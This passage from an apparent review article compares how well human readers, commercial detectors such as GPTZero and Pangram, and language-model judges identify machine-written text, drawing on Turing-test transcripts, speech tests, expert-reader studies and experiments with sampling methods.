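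None of those machines had passed a three-party test. Transcripts are now available for one that did. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave detectors and model judges 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. Like the original human judges, they had to say which conversation in each pair was with a person. The commercial detector GPTZero was right for 89.4% of pairs when it saw only the witnesses' messages. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right for 77.9%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 75.9%, and the original human judges for 54.6%.

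The persona accounts for much of the difference. In this sample, human judges were right 69% of the time against machines without a persona and 40% of the time against machines with one. The model judges also became less accurate, with Claude Opus 4.6 falling from 96% to 59% and GPT-5.5 from 93% to 58%. GPTZero did about as well in both cases. The persona therefore changed how people and language models judged the conversation but left traces that a detector could still use. Live judges had more information than GPTZero because they chose the questions and saw how long each reply took, so a lack of information doesn't explain their errors.

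Only some detectors succeed where people fail. Hager and colleagues also ran DetectGPT, which works like the better method in the 2024 study. With the same small scoring model, it was right for 46% of pairs, no better than guessing. A classifier based on word frequencies did no better, even after training on labelled transcripts from the same collection, while a small language model with that training reached 78%. The useful clues evidently involve more than which words the witnesses chose.

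GPTZero was right for only 59% of the pairs that included ELIZA, which both leading model judges identified every time. GPTZero was trained on the output of modern language models, and ELIZA doesn't write like one. GPTZero and the best model judges are also newer than the witnesses in these games and may have had similar text in their training data, so they might do worse against the latest models. GPTZero's 89.4% accuracy is for choosing between two conversations. When it had to label a single conversation, it was right 77% of the time, so a moderator with one suspicious account could not count on the higher figure.

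### Group chats and spoken conversation

Machines don't pass in every live setting. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes short, unstructured group chats in which people and AI agents talked and then judged whether the others were human. People told the two apart fairly accurately, though they mistook some of the agents for humans. The agents were poor judges and answered "human" too often. The people made more spelling mistakes than the machines. At least some of the agents ran on fairly small open models, so the result doesn't contradict the one for GPT-4.5.

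Machines can make more kinds of mistakes in speech than in text. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the first Turing test of systems that both listen and reply in speech. The test was only partly live, because the judges heard recordings and could not ask questions. To make the recordings, 28 volunteers in a studio held conversations of about 20 to 60 seconds, in English or Chinese, with nine systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The volunteers knew they were talking to a machine. In an online game, 397 other people listened to the recordings and judged whether the second speaker was human or machine, giving 2,968 verdicts by September 2025.

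All nine systems failed clearly. Listeners judged them human between 7% and 31% of the time, and judged real people human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. Even for the most successful system, that implies a sensitivity (d′) of at least 1. Several design choices favoured the machines. The researchers dropped recordings in which a system identified itself as an AI, evened out the pauses between speakers, and left out many human conversations with interruptions, which most systems couldn't imitate. Some systems also had instructions to play a human role, such as the volunteer's mother asking about an exam, but none had a persona the researchers had selected for its success with judges.

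The systems came close to people on ratings of logic and of memory for earlier remarks. Their main problem was delivery. Their rhythm was regular, their stress was weak or misplaced, and they produced few of the hesitations and breaks that people do. But a better voice alone might not be enough. Li and colleagues also had speech synthesisers read out scripts, some of them adapted from real conversations. Listeners judged these human more often than most of the nine systems, although the voices had similar flaws.

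Experience seems to have helped listeners more than it helped Jones and Bergen's judges. The listeners most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar. Li and colleagues also asked nine general-purpose AI models to judge the same recordings, and the models were unreliable.

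## Readers and detectors judging the same texts

Listeners who were familiar with AI did better than others in the speech test, so an average over all judges can hide differences in skill. Two studies from 2025 compared people with programs on finished texts, and their results seem to conflict on whether readers can recognize machine-generated writing. In the Japanese survey, people did no better than guessing, while a program was almost never wrong. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, found five readers whose majority vote was right for 299 of 300 articles, which beat most of the detectors they tested.

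### The Japanese survey

Zaitsu and colleagues took 100 public comments from a government website and had seven AI systems write 50 more each, giving them little except a title and a role such as "general citizen". Survey respondents saw only eight of these 450 comments, one from each source, chosen because they were short. Of the 1,103 people who responded, the researchers kept the 403 who had followed an instruction placed in a ninth text and spent at least three minutes on the survey, an average of at least twenty seconds per text.

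Respondents correctly flagged Claude 3.5's comment 57% of the time, Llama 3.1's 56% of the time, and o1's only 26% of the time. Many answered that they couldn't say. Excluding those answers, respondents were right 51% of the time about the machine comments and 49% of the time about the human one, about what guessing would produce.

The readers may have been reacting to one unusually convincing comment by o1. On the features the program counted, o1's comments were on average no closer to human ones than those of the older GPT-4o. The program probably didn't measure whatever made o1's comment seem human.

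### The American articles

Russell and colleagues collected 150 non-fiction articles from eight American publications, including The New York Times and National Geographic. For each one, a language model wrote an article of about the same length from the same title and subtitle. Readers saw the articles without titles, in sets of 60, half by people and half by machines. They didn't know that the articles came in pairs. For each article, they decided whether a person or a machine had written it, rated their confidence and wrote a paragraph of explanation. Nobody told them which verdicts were wrong. They judged eight to twelve articles an hour.

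Nine people judged the first set, in which GPT-4o wrote the machine articles. Four didn't use language models, or didn't use them for writing. They flagged 57% of the machine articles and 52% of the human ones, a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.1. The other five often used language models for writing or editing. On average, they flagged 93% of the machine articles and 3% of the human ones, a d′ of about 3.3.

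Only these five experts judged the other four sets. In two of those sets, labeled "disguised" in the table, the researchers had tried to make the machine articles harder to detect. The table shows the share of machine articles each judge caught in each set, and the share of all 150 human articles each judge wrongly flagged.

| Judge | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, disguised | o1-pro | o1-pro, disguised | Human articles wrongly flagged |
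|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the five experts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 0% |
| Expert 1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 90% | 7% |
| Expert 2 | 97% | 80% | 87% | 90% | 87% | 12% |
| Expert 3 | 87% | 100% | 93% | 17% | 0% | 2% |
| Expert 4 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Expert 5 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 1% |
| Pangram | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 3% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 97% | 100% | 77% | 47% | 1% |
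| Binoculars | 100% | 93% | 60% | 73% | 7% | 1% |

Pangram and GPTZero are commercial classifiers, and the row for Pangram shows results for a version with extra training on disguised text. Binoculars is a free program that compares the word probabilities of two language models. Only Pangram caught as many machine articles as the experts' majority vote, but it wrongly flagged four human ones.

The majority vote accounts for much of the experts' success. On average, a single expert caught 87% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged 6% of the human ones, a worse performance than Pangram's. If five such judges made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would catch about 98% and wrongly flag about 0.2%, close to the actual result. An editor who asks one experienced colleague would probably get accuracy closer to the individual figures.

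Expert 3 did well on the first three sets, then caught only five of the 30 o1-pro articles and none of the disguised ones. This copyeditor, who used ChatGPT every day, took contractions, slang and words such as "just" and "actually" as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used them often. Expert 3's explanations never mentioned formality in the second and third sets, but two thirds of them did once o1-pro was the author. The model came out during the study, so none of the experts had seen its writing. The other four experts adapted without being told that anything had changed, though they became less confident.

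### How the experts qualified

Russell and colleagues wanted to find the upper limit of human ability to detect machine-written text, so they selected people who were good at it. Their study therefore doesn't show that anyone who often uses ChatGPT for writing can do this, although the paper's title suggests it. Of the first five people they tested, only one did well, an editor who worked on machine-written text every day. They then recruited ten more people with similar experience and gave them five articles that most of the first group had got wrong. Five of the ten judged at least four correctly, and four of those then scored at least 90% on the first set. The other six experienced users did not qualify, though the short test was deliberately hard.

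The experts' scores on the first set partly reflect how the experts were selected. The results for the other four sets don't have this problem, because the researchers had already chosen their readers. On those sets, the majority was right about 239 of 240 articles. The majority wrongly flagged none of the 150 human-written articles, but with a sample that size, the group's true false positive rate could still be as high as 2%. Five readers are also too few to show how common the skill is.

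Neither regular use of AI nor writing for a living seems to be enough to make someone good at recognising AI text. One of the four novices used language models daily, though not for writing, and another was a copywriter and author who never used them. In *How different judgment strategies affect accuracy in generative AI text discrimination*, Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 390 responses to the Japanese survey and found no reliable link between accuracy and how often people used language models for writing. They found modest differences between individuals. Their model estimates that someone one standard deviation above average would be right about 57% of the time. But with only eight verdicts per person, a survey like this could easily miss a few excellent readers.

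### What the experts noticed

The novices rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average, nearly as high as the experts' 4.4. They treated any fancy word as a sign of a machine, while the experts knew which words models overused at the time, such as "testament" and "crucial". The novices also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, though people make more mistakes. They took a neutral tone as a sign of AI too, which is unreliable for news articles.

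The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure, such as the habit of listing exactly three things, in 36%. About a quarter of the explanations concerned grammar and punctuation, and nearly as many concerned originality. Expert 5 often considered whether quotations sounded like real speech, and Expert 4 looked at how specific the details were and why the author had included them. Only Expert 1 noticed how often the names Emily and Sarah came up. At least one of them appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's.

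A journalist might interview someone called Sarah, so the name suggests machine authorship only to a reader who knows how often it appears in machine text. The experts had learned such frequencies through their work, but only roughly. When they mistook human writing for machine output, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the author had used a word like "delve".

Russell and colleagues also compiled the experts' clues into a guide and gave it to GPT-4o. The model then caught 78% of the machine articles but only 3% of the disguised ones by o1-pro, and it wrongly flagged about 10% of human articles. Evidently, either the guide left out some of what the experts knew or GPT-4o couldn't apply it as they did.

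In the Japanese survey, people who gave more thorough explanations were hardly more accurate. Zaitsu and colleagues used a program to sort the explanations into four groups. Respondents who wrote about overall structure or originality were right 45% of the time, compared with 41% for those who cited little more than a feeling. Undecided answers counted as wrong. Each person gave only one explanation for all eight verdicts, so this is a rough measure of how they judged.

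### Training and feedback

Readers were relying on unhelpful clues before ChatGPT existed. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark and colleagues had people judge stories, news articles and recipes. According to a summary by Zaitsu and colleagues, people were right 58% of the time for GPT-2 texts and 50% for texts by its successor, GPT-3. Short training sessions raised accuracy only to about 55%, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews.

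Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) reached a similar result in *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed*. In six experiments, 4,600 participants judged whether a person or an AI had written self-descriptions like those in job applications or dating profiles, and were right 50–52% of the time. Of the reasons they gave, 40% concerned content, such as family and life experiences, 28% concerned grammar, including the use of "I", and 24% concerned tone, such as warmth. Only some of the features they relied on helped to predict the source. Telling participants whether they had been right didn't improve their accuracy.

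Feedback did help in a later experiment. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, showed 254 Czech speakers, most of them students or graduates, 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words. Both passages in a pair continued the same text, one written by a person and the other by GPT-4o. Participants said which passage the person had written and how sure they were. About half learned the answer after each pair, and the rest learned only their final score. The first group was right 65.1% of the time and the second 55.4%.

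Readers had to choose between two texts, which is easier than judging one alone. Their scores correspond to only about 61% and 54% accuracy on single texts, so the trained readers were still far from expert. But the trained readers' score of 65.1% includes the early pairs, before they had learned much. Their odds of answering correctly rose by about 5% with each pair, while the group without feedback did not improve.

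The participants found the machine's passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs, yet they tended to assume that the more readable passage was human. They also expected machine text to be stiff and formal. Feedback weakened both assumptions, although the researchers never explained which clues to use. People who were completely sure of an answer were wrong more than half the time without feedback, but the most confident answers were usually right with it. Some participants without feedback were wrong consistently, probably because they kept following a bad rule. How often someone used AI made no significant difference in either group, perhaps because using a chatbot seldom involves guessing whether it wrote a text.

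It isn't clear why feedback helped here but not in the experiments by Jakesch and colleagues. The Czech readers could compare two passages directly. GPT-4o also ran at temperature 0, so it always picked the most likely word, which may have given its writing more regular patterns for readers to learn. All the machine passages came from one model in one session, so the experiment didn't test whether the skill lasts or carries over to other models.

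Other attempts to teach or practise the skill have gone less well. *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Farrell, in which only two of 23 translation students did notably well after training. That many would succeed by luck about 10% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that even those two had the skill. In *TURING* (2026), practice barely improved the readers' accuracy, and two detectors were clearly more accurate than the readers, at 88%.

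### Readers and newer models

The experts in Russell and colleagues' study read text from models that are now about two years old. Hack, Resnik and colleagues tested readers on newer models in *Confidence without consensus?* (2026). They had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each write abstracts for 15 published urology studies, working from the body of each paper. Eight urologists, seven of them still in training, read these 45 abstracts and the 15 originals. The urologists flagged 49.3% of the machine abstracts as machine-written.

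Hack and colleagues describe the detection rate as roughly chance, but it should be compared with the 37.6% of human abstracts that the urologists wrongly flagged. The two rates give a d′ of about 0.3, which is at best a slight ability to tell machine abstracts from human ones. By model, d′ ranged from almost zero for Claude to about 0.5 for GPT-5.5, whose abstracts contained twice as many numbers as the others. The urologists agreed with each other no more than chance would predict, so they probably shared no reliable clue. Their confidence did not predict their accuracy.

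Many other specialists have failed similar tests. The review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) lists coaches reading marathon training plans, surgeons reading application essays and therapists reading psychological advice. Several of these studies had fewer than ten readers, and they mostly tested knowledge of a subject rather than of how language models write. The evidence in *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) is weaker than its 2,318 verdicts on news items suggest. It concludes that people can't tell machine writing from human writing, but about 98% of its items were machine-made, so perhaps 50 verdicts concerned human writing, and its newest model was GPT-4o.

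After learning that they had preferred a machine's text in a blind comparison, many of the professional writers interviewed for *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) said they could no longer confidently tell good machine writing from human writing. But they had been asked only to choose the better text, so the comparison did not test whether they could identify the machine's.

None of these studies repeated Russell and colleagues' test, in which readers first had to prove their skill, so nobody has shown whether such readers can still identify machine text. Expert 3's results give reason to doubt it, because a single new model made that reader's method useless. Machine text can still be identified, however. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues tested detectors and model judges on 36,427 documents. The team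 included Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, as well as a researcher from Pangram. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the latest version of Pangram each caught 97% of the fully machine-written documents. Of 9,687 human documents in English, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. When the model judges explained their verdicts, they cited much the same features that earlier studies had found in machine text. If experts do fail on current models, it is therefore more likely because they miss these features than because the features are gone, at least in texts like these.

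### Why the answers differ

*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* compares the Japanese and American results and concludes that human accuracy depends strongly on experimental conditions. The two studies differ in language, type of text, length and reading time, so comparing them directly can't show which condition matters most. The first set of American articles allows a better comparison, because novices and experts read the same 60 articles under the same instructions. The novices did about as badly as the Japanese respondents, whose accuracy was close to chance, while the experts, who had been selected for their skill at this task, were almost always right.

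How well people recognize machine-generated writing also depends on the kind of text. A full article with quotations, named sources and a conclusion has many places where a machine's habits can show, while a 100-word passage has few. A scientific abstract follows a set form, which leaves people less room to write differently from a machine. Zaitsu and colleagues cite a study by Chein and colleagues in which people were right 57% of the time for texts such as news but 78% for social media comments. *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays* reports that medical and humanities experts could also identify ChatGPT's essays when they saw them beside essays by medical students.

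There is less evidence about the effect of language. Milička and colleagues expected Czech to make the task easier, because most models were trained on little of it, yet readers without feedback were right only 55% of the time. Nobody in these studies looked for expert readers of Czech or Japanese, as Russell and colleagues did for English, so the poor results in those languages come from ordinary readers.

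Headlines such as dpa's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) present an average as if it were true of every reader. If one reader in fifty were right 95% of the time and the rest guessed, the average accuracy in a survey would be 51%.

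## Whether the clues are absent or people miss them

When readers' average accuracy is close to chance, the clues may be absent (a failure of encoding), or readers may not be using them correctly (a failure of readout). The results from expert readers of American articles suggest a failure of readout, at least for that material. To measure both kinds of failure in one experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested how well some simple features of an answer reveal its source, which of those features people and GPT models used, and whether the judges could say what they had relied on.

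### Correct answers to the same stories

Zhao and colleagues used answers to eight of the Strange Stories, a psychological test of how well people understand what others are thinking. Each story describes a small social scene involving something like a lie, irony or a misunderstanding, and readers explain in their own words what a character meant or why. The answers came from people and from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, which nobody had told to imitate a person. The researchers kept only fully correct answers, so that judges couldn't recognise the human by a mistake. This removed 105 of the 400 human answers in the first set, but only one of GPT-4's 120. They then matched each remaining machine answer with a human answer to the same story, which gave 119 pairs with GPT-4 and 120 with GPT-5.

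The 3,824 human judges were native English speakers recruited through Prolific. Each saw only one pair of answers, so nobody could improve with practice, and had to pick out either the human answer or the machine's. They then rated their confidence and explained their choice. GPT-4 and GPT-5 did the same task, each on the pairs that contained its own answers.

The table gives each judge's d′, with a rough accuracy in brackets. In a choice between two answers, a judge with no preference for the first or the second is right in a proportion Φ(d′/2) of cases. The function Φ reverses z, turning a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. (These are d′ values for pairs, which run higher than single-item ones.)

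| Judge and task | Pairs with GPT-4 | Pairs with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People, finding the machine | 1.36 (75%) | 0.77 (65%) |
| People, finding the human | 1.10 (71%) | 0.27 (55%) |
| The GPT model, finding the machine | 0.79 (65%) | 2.09 (85%) |
| The GPT model, finding the human | −1.11 (29%) | 2.01 (84%) |

The percentages for GPT-5 as a judge are too low. Zhao and colleagues calculated d′ separately for each pair and task, from only eight verdicts, and used a standard correction that keeps the result finite. Under that correction, even a judge who made no mistakes would get a d′ of 2.56, which converts to 90%. Without it, GPT-5 was probably right a little over 90% of the time. Removing the correction also raises the human figures by perhaps one to three percentage points.

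Since every pair contained one human answer and one machine answer, finding the machine and finding the human are logically the same task. But GPT-4 did fairly well at finding the machine and badly at finding the human, because it tended to choose the longer answer whichever task it was given, and the longer answer was usually the machine's. It also tended to choose the first answer. People were better at finding the machine too, though the difference was much smaller. Perhaps they have a clearer idea of how a chatbot writes than of how a stranger does, but the experiment didn't test this.

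### How much the answers reveal

To measure encoding, Zhao and colleagues took twelve possible clues from the explanations that human and model judges had written. The clues were length, amount of detail, typing errors, redundancy, analytical tone, punctuation, variety of vocabulary, readability, conversational tone, references to emotions, references to social life, and factual errors about the story. Software measured most of them, and a researcher marked redundancy and factual errors by hand.

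For each pair, they calculated how much the two answers differed on each feature. A logistic regression then used a weighted sum of these differences to estimate which answer was human. This simple formula was right for 98.3% of the pairs with GPT-4 and 92.5% of the pairs with GPT-5. GPT-4's answers were longer and more repetitive than people's and had fewer typing errors. GPT-5's answers were not noticeably longer than people's, but they had denser punctuation and still had fewer typing errors.

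GPT-5's answers therefore contained a good deal of information about their source, although people looking for the human answer were right only about 55% of the time. The formula may even understate this information, because it used only twelve features of the text. But the paper doesn't say whether the researchers tested the formula on different pairs from the ones they used to set its weights. If they used the same pairs, 92.5% is somewhat too high. This can't explain much of the gap between the formula and people, because GPT-5 judged about as accurately as the formula without any labelled pairs to learn from.

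The result is less certain to hold for other writing. Volunteers typed the human answers into an online study and had no reason to proofread, so typing errors would be a much poorer clue in a published article. All the answers were short, in English, and of one kind, and the models came from two generations of one company's products. A model instructed to sound human might leave fewer of these clues, or different ones.

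### Which clues people used

Zhao and colleagues then fitted the same kind of formula to the judges' verdicts instead of the true sources. Its weights show which features made a judge more likely to call an answer human. The researchers compared these weights with the ones that identified the source, using a score they call alignment. The score is 1 if the judge gave every feature the right relative weight in the right direction, around 0 if the two sets of weights are unrelated, and −1 if the relative weights were right but every direction was reversed.

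With GPT-4's answers, people scored 0.78 when looking for the machine and 0.70 when looking for the human. They treated long answers as machine-made, which worked for that model. With GPT-5's answers, their scores fell to 0.62 and 0.35. They still gave length considerable weight, although it no longer helped, and made little use of punctuation and typing errors. GPT-5, as a judge, scored 0.92 in both tasks. It correctly treated dense punctuation and repetition as signs of a machine in these answers, and typing errors as signs of a person.

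Zhao and colleagues suggest that people had learned their rules from older chatbots and hadn't updated them. The same thing happened to the copyeditor who did well on GPT-4o's articles and then missed nearly all of o1-pro's. The explanation has some support. When looking for GPT-5's answer, judges who used chatbots at least a few times a week were more accurate, didn't rely on length, and used punctuation and typing errors correctly. But they did no better at finding the human answer. They may also differ from other people in age or education, so the comparison doesn't prove that using chatbots taught them better rules.

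Comparing percentages may overstate how much outdated rules contributed to the decline. The formula's accuracy fell by only six percentage points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while people's fell by about 10 and 16, but a small drop from near 100% can represent a large loss of information. Measured as d′, the formula's performance fell from about 4.2 to 2.9. When people were looking for the machine, their d′ was about a third of the formula's for GPT-4 and a little over a quarter for GPT-5, so weaker clues could account for most of that decline. When they were looking for the human, their d′ fell from about a quarter of the formula's to less than a tenth, so people clearly got worse at using the clues that remained. These ratios are rough, because the formula's 98.3% accuracy for GPT-4 comes from only 119 pairs, and a few more errors would change its d′ a lot. Even with GPT-4, people used well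 under half of what the formula could detect in both tasks.

### Whether judges know what they rely on

A judge can use a clue without being able to name it. To test this, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o read all the judges' explanations and record which of the twelve features each explanation mentioned, and whether the judge took the feature as a sign of a person or a machine. Two researchers checked about a tenth of the explanations by hand and mostly agreed with GPT-4o. The team then compared the clues the judges reported with the ones that predicted their verdicts, a comparison they call *meta-readout*.

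People judging GPT-4's answers described their own rules fairly well, with alignment scores of 0.64 and 0.62. GPT-4 scored 0.18 at best. In the second round, GPT-5 scored 0.30 in both tasks, well below the human judges of the same answers. It usually named features that predicted its verdicts, but it often got the direction wrong. It said an analytical tone, high readability and plenty of detail were signs of a machine, yet it tended to judge answers with those features as human. In this experiment, people described the clues better than GPT-5 but used them poorly, whereas GPT-5 used them well.

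People weren't especially good at explaining their choices either. When they tried to identify GPT-5's answer, the features they mentioned matched the ones that predicted their choices no better than chance. Since the list of features came from the judges' explanations, the test couldn't reveal clues that no judge had mentioned.

There is also a statistical reason to be careful about GPT-5's low score. Each weight describes a feature's effect when the other features stay the same. Detailed answers may look machine-made in general, but when two answers have the same punctuation and redundancy, the more detailed one may more often be the person's. GPT-5's explanation could then be true of detailed answers in general and still be marked wrong. To settle this, the researchers would have to edit one feature at a time and see whether the verdicts change.

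### Language models as judges

GPT-5 was far better than GPT-4 at telling its own answers from people's, and later models have kept improving on longer texts. Desai and colleagues gave 72 models released since July 2024 the same 860 documents and asked who had written the prose and who had come up with the ideas. The documents came from collections of news, fiction, student essays, peer reviews and other writing. The models had no examples to learn from and no web access. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right about who wrote the prose 55% of the time. GPT-5.2, from late 2025, reached 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, reached 94%.

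These figures give equal weight to four kinds of document. A person wrote the prose in two of them, using their own ideas in one and a machine's in the other, and a machine wrote the prose in the remaining two. A judge who always answered "human" would score 50%, and GPT-4o did barely better than that. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 94% understates its accuracy on clear cases. It was weakest on human text that a language model had rewritten or polished, getting 81% right. Desai and colleagues count all such text as machine prose, but some of it could reasonably be called human. In the lightest versions from one collection, the model had changed a median of only 2% of the words.

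Pangram wasn't scored on the polished texts because it is designed to ignore light editing. On the other three kinds, it averaged 97.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 99%. The difference is two of the 50 stories that people wrote from a machine's ideas, so the two systems did about equally well. Claude Fable 5.2 also attributed the ideas to a machine in all but one of those stories. Clues to a machine's involvement can therefore remain even when a person chooses all the words.

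One author works for Pangram, which gave the project free credits. This is unlikely to explain the main result, which is unfavorable to Pangram. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well and cost $27 per thousand documents, compared with $376 for Pangram at its standard price. Desai and colleagues also cite a September 2026 evaluation by Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, which found Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra competitive with commercial detectors.

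A more serious concern is that these public collections may have been in the models' training data. Desai and colleagues therefore tested two models on 200 stories newer than that data. Accuracy on the prose was less than two points lower than on the older fiction. They also tested models on 1,000 American news articles from two days in November 2026. Pangram labelled 188 of these as machine-written. Claude Fable 5.2 agreed with Pangram on 95% of the 188, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon agreed on only 77% and 78%.

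Nobody knows who wrote those articles, but Pangram rarely flags human writing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested Pangram's previous version on 20,100 web pages from a period chosen to contain little or no machine text, and the detector flagged two. At that rate, hardly any of the 188 labels would be wrong. If the news articles are similar enough to those pages, two leading models missed about a fifth of the machine-written news that Pangram caught, so they may not match it on every kind of text.

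Zhao and colleagues speculate that as models learn to write more like people, they also become better readers of human writing, much as chess players or doctors learn to notice what novices overlook. Desai and colleagues suggest a simpler cause, that newer models have trained on web data containing a lot of machine text. They cite an estimate that 31% of the text in a quality-filtered sample of the web from August 2026 was machine-made. Consistent with this, they found that Claude Opus 5.5 could name the exact model behind about half of the texts by three older systems, but none of those by 24 models released in 2026. The two explanations are compatible. Across 61 models, accuracy at this task had a 0.94 correlation with general ability, and newer models tend to have both more ability and more machine text in their training data.

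Newer models are also better at judging conversations. On the transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, Hager and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 picked the human in 40% of pairs, which is worse than guessing, GPT-4 in 48%, and GPT-5.5 in 76%. But the nine models that Li and colleagues tested on recordings of spoken conversations in 2025 were right 45% of the time on average and 63% at best, compared with 73% for people.

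### What is left of the difference between judge and detector

Until recently, judges and detectors were easy to tell apart because a judge read the text and could give reasons, while a detector returned a score. Claude Fable 5.2 reads the text as a judge does, lists its evidence with quotations, and is as accurate as a detector. Detectors are also becoming more like judges. *Show, Don't TELL* (2026) describes one that explains its verdicts and scores almost the same as Pangram.

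Even adjustable thresholds are no longer unique to detectors. Desai and colleagues asked each model to estimate what share of a text was machine-written, and normally classed the text as machine prose if the estimate was at least half. With the threshold set to allow a 1% false positive rate on English texts, Claude Opus 5.5's true positive rate rose from 93% to 96%, with polished texts included.

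The reasons a model judge gives would be an advantage if they were the actual reasons for its verdict, because a teacher could check them and an accused student could answer them. Some evidence suggests that newer models' reasons are sensible, since different models mostly point to the same passages and the features they cite match earlier research. But the models agree more about the verdict than about what decided it. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement, pairs of leading models scored 0.96 or 0.97 on who wrote the prose, 0.74 to 0.81 on what the evidence was, and 0.63 to 0.68 on which evidence was decisive.

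In about one in ten explanations of fully human documents, Claude Opus 5.5 argued that a date in the text placed it before language models existed. To test whether such dates affected the verdict, Desai and colleagues changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents that mentioned one. The model's verdict on the prose changed for four of them, the same number as when they reran the original documents. The date therefore seldom decided the verdict, although the explanations cited it. Asking for reasons also made little difference to accuracy on prose. GPT-6.1 Sol was right 88.3% of the time when asked only for a verdict and 89.8% when it had to set out its evidence first. So even a convincing explanation gives a teacher little evidence of how the model reached its verdict.

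The two kinds of program still fail in different ways. In the transcripts of the five-minute games, personas made the model judges much less accurate but hardly affected GPTZero, which did poorly only on the old chatbot ELIZA. Hager and colleagues attribute this to the model judges' use of meaning and conversational flow, and GPTZero's use of statistical patterns. Nobody has yet repeated the persona test with the models that match Pangram. Zhao and colleagues' machine answers were written without personas, so GPT-5's high score in their experiment doesn't show that it would identify answers written with one.

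The success of model judges also affects Watt's 1996 proposal to put a machine in the judge's place and test whether it attributes minds to others as people do. The machine would pass if it performed about as well as human judges. By that standard, GPT-5 fails because it is more accurate than they are. Watt allowed that a machine might do better than people because it had a different kind of intelligence. But Hager and colleagues point out that GPTZero also beats human judges without any understanding of minds, so a high score can't show that the judge understands minds.

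## How changes to the generator move the two verdicts

Most of the experiments so far changed the judge and kept the texts the same. Other experiments changed how a model produces text and checked whether readers or detectors then rated it as more human. If readers and detectors relied on the same clues, a change that misled one would usually mislead the other.

### Three ways to choose the next word

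In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019), Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues kept OpenAI's GPT-2 the same and changed only the rule for drawing each word from its probabilities.

The simplest rule is *untruncated* sampling, which draws from the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) using the model's exact probabilities. Thousands of these tokens are unlikely, but their small probabilities add up. Suppose words that don't fit have a combined probability of 1% at every step. A passage of 192 tokens, the longest in the experiment, then has an 85% chance of containing at least one such word.

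*Top-k* sampling keeps only the k most probable words (40 in this experiment) and rescales their probabilities to total 100%. Because k is the same whatever the sentence, it keeps far too many words after "The capital of France is" and discards most of the hundreds that would make sense after "She opened the drawer and found a".

*Nucleus* sampling, the top-p setting described earlier, keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a fixed share, here 96%, so the number kept varies from step to step. When GPT-2 started a passage without a prompt, it chose from about 3,000 tokens for the first position and more than 500 on average after that.

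For each rule, Ippolito and colleagues trained a classifier on about 250,000 machine passages and as many passages of web text like GPT-2's training data. The classifier was a version of BERT, a Google language model that researchers often adapt for such tasks. The first human judges were crowd workers, who were right only about half the time. The researchers then recruited university students and went through ten examples with them as a group. The table shows accuracy on 192-token passages.

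| Sampling method | BERT classifier | Classifier using only word counts | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k (k = 40) | 88% | 79% | 64% |
| Nucleus (p = 0.96) | 81% | 60% | 77% |
| Untruncated | 79% | 59% | 71% |

The classifier detected top-k text most easily, while students found it the hardest to detect. Each word is a reasonable choice, so readers find little to object to, but common words appear too often. With top-k, the 500 most common tokens accounted for up to 80% of the opening words, while human text and the other two methods needed at least 1,100 tokens to reach that share. This is why counting words worked so well on top-k text but so poorly on the rest. Students were better at noticing errors of meaning, such as a passage that called Atlanta the "information hub of the nation's capital".

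Ippolito and colleagues conclude that as a generator is allowed to choose more unlikely words, people get better at detecting its text and programs get worse. The change from top-k to nucleus sampling fits this, but the change from nucleus to untruncated sampling doesn't. Untruncated sampling allows the most unlikely words, yet the students did best on nucleus text. Their six-point advantage may be due to chance, since there were only about 80 student verdicts on machine passages for each method, and Ippolito and colleagues treat the two kinds of text as equally hard for people. It is also unclear which kind was harder for the classifier, because its accuracy was slightly higher on nucleus text but its AUC was slightly lower (0.89, compared with 0.92 for untruncated text). The experiment therefore shows a large difference between top-k and the other two methods, but it doesn't show that people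 steadily improve as detectors get worse.

The classifier also relied on traces specific to the kind of text it was trained on. After training on top-k text, it was right only 44% of the time on untruncated text, because it labelled almost everything as human-written.

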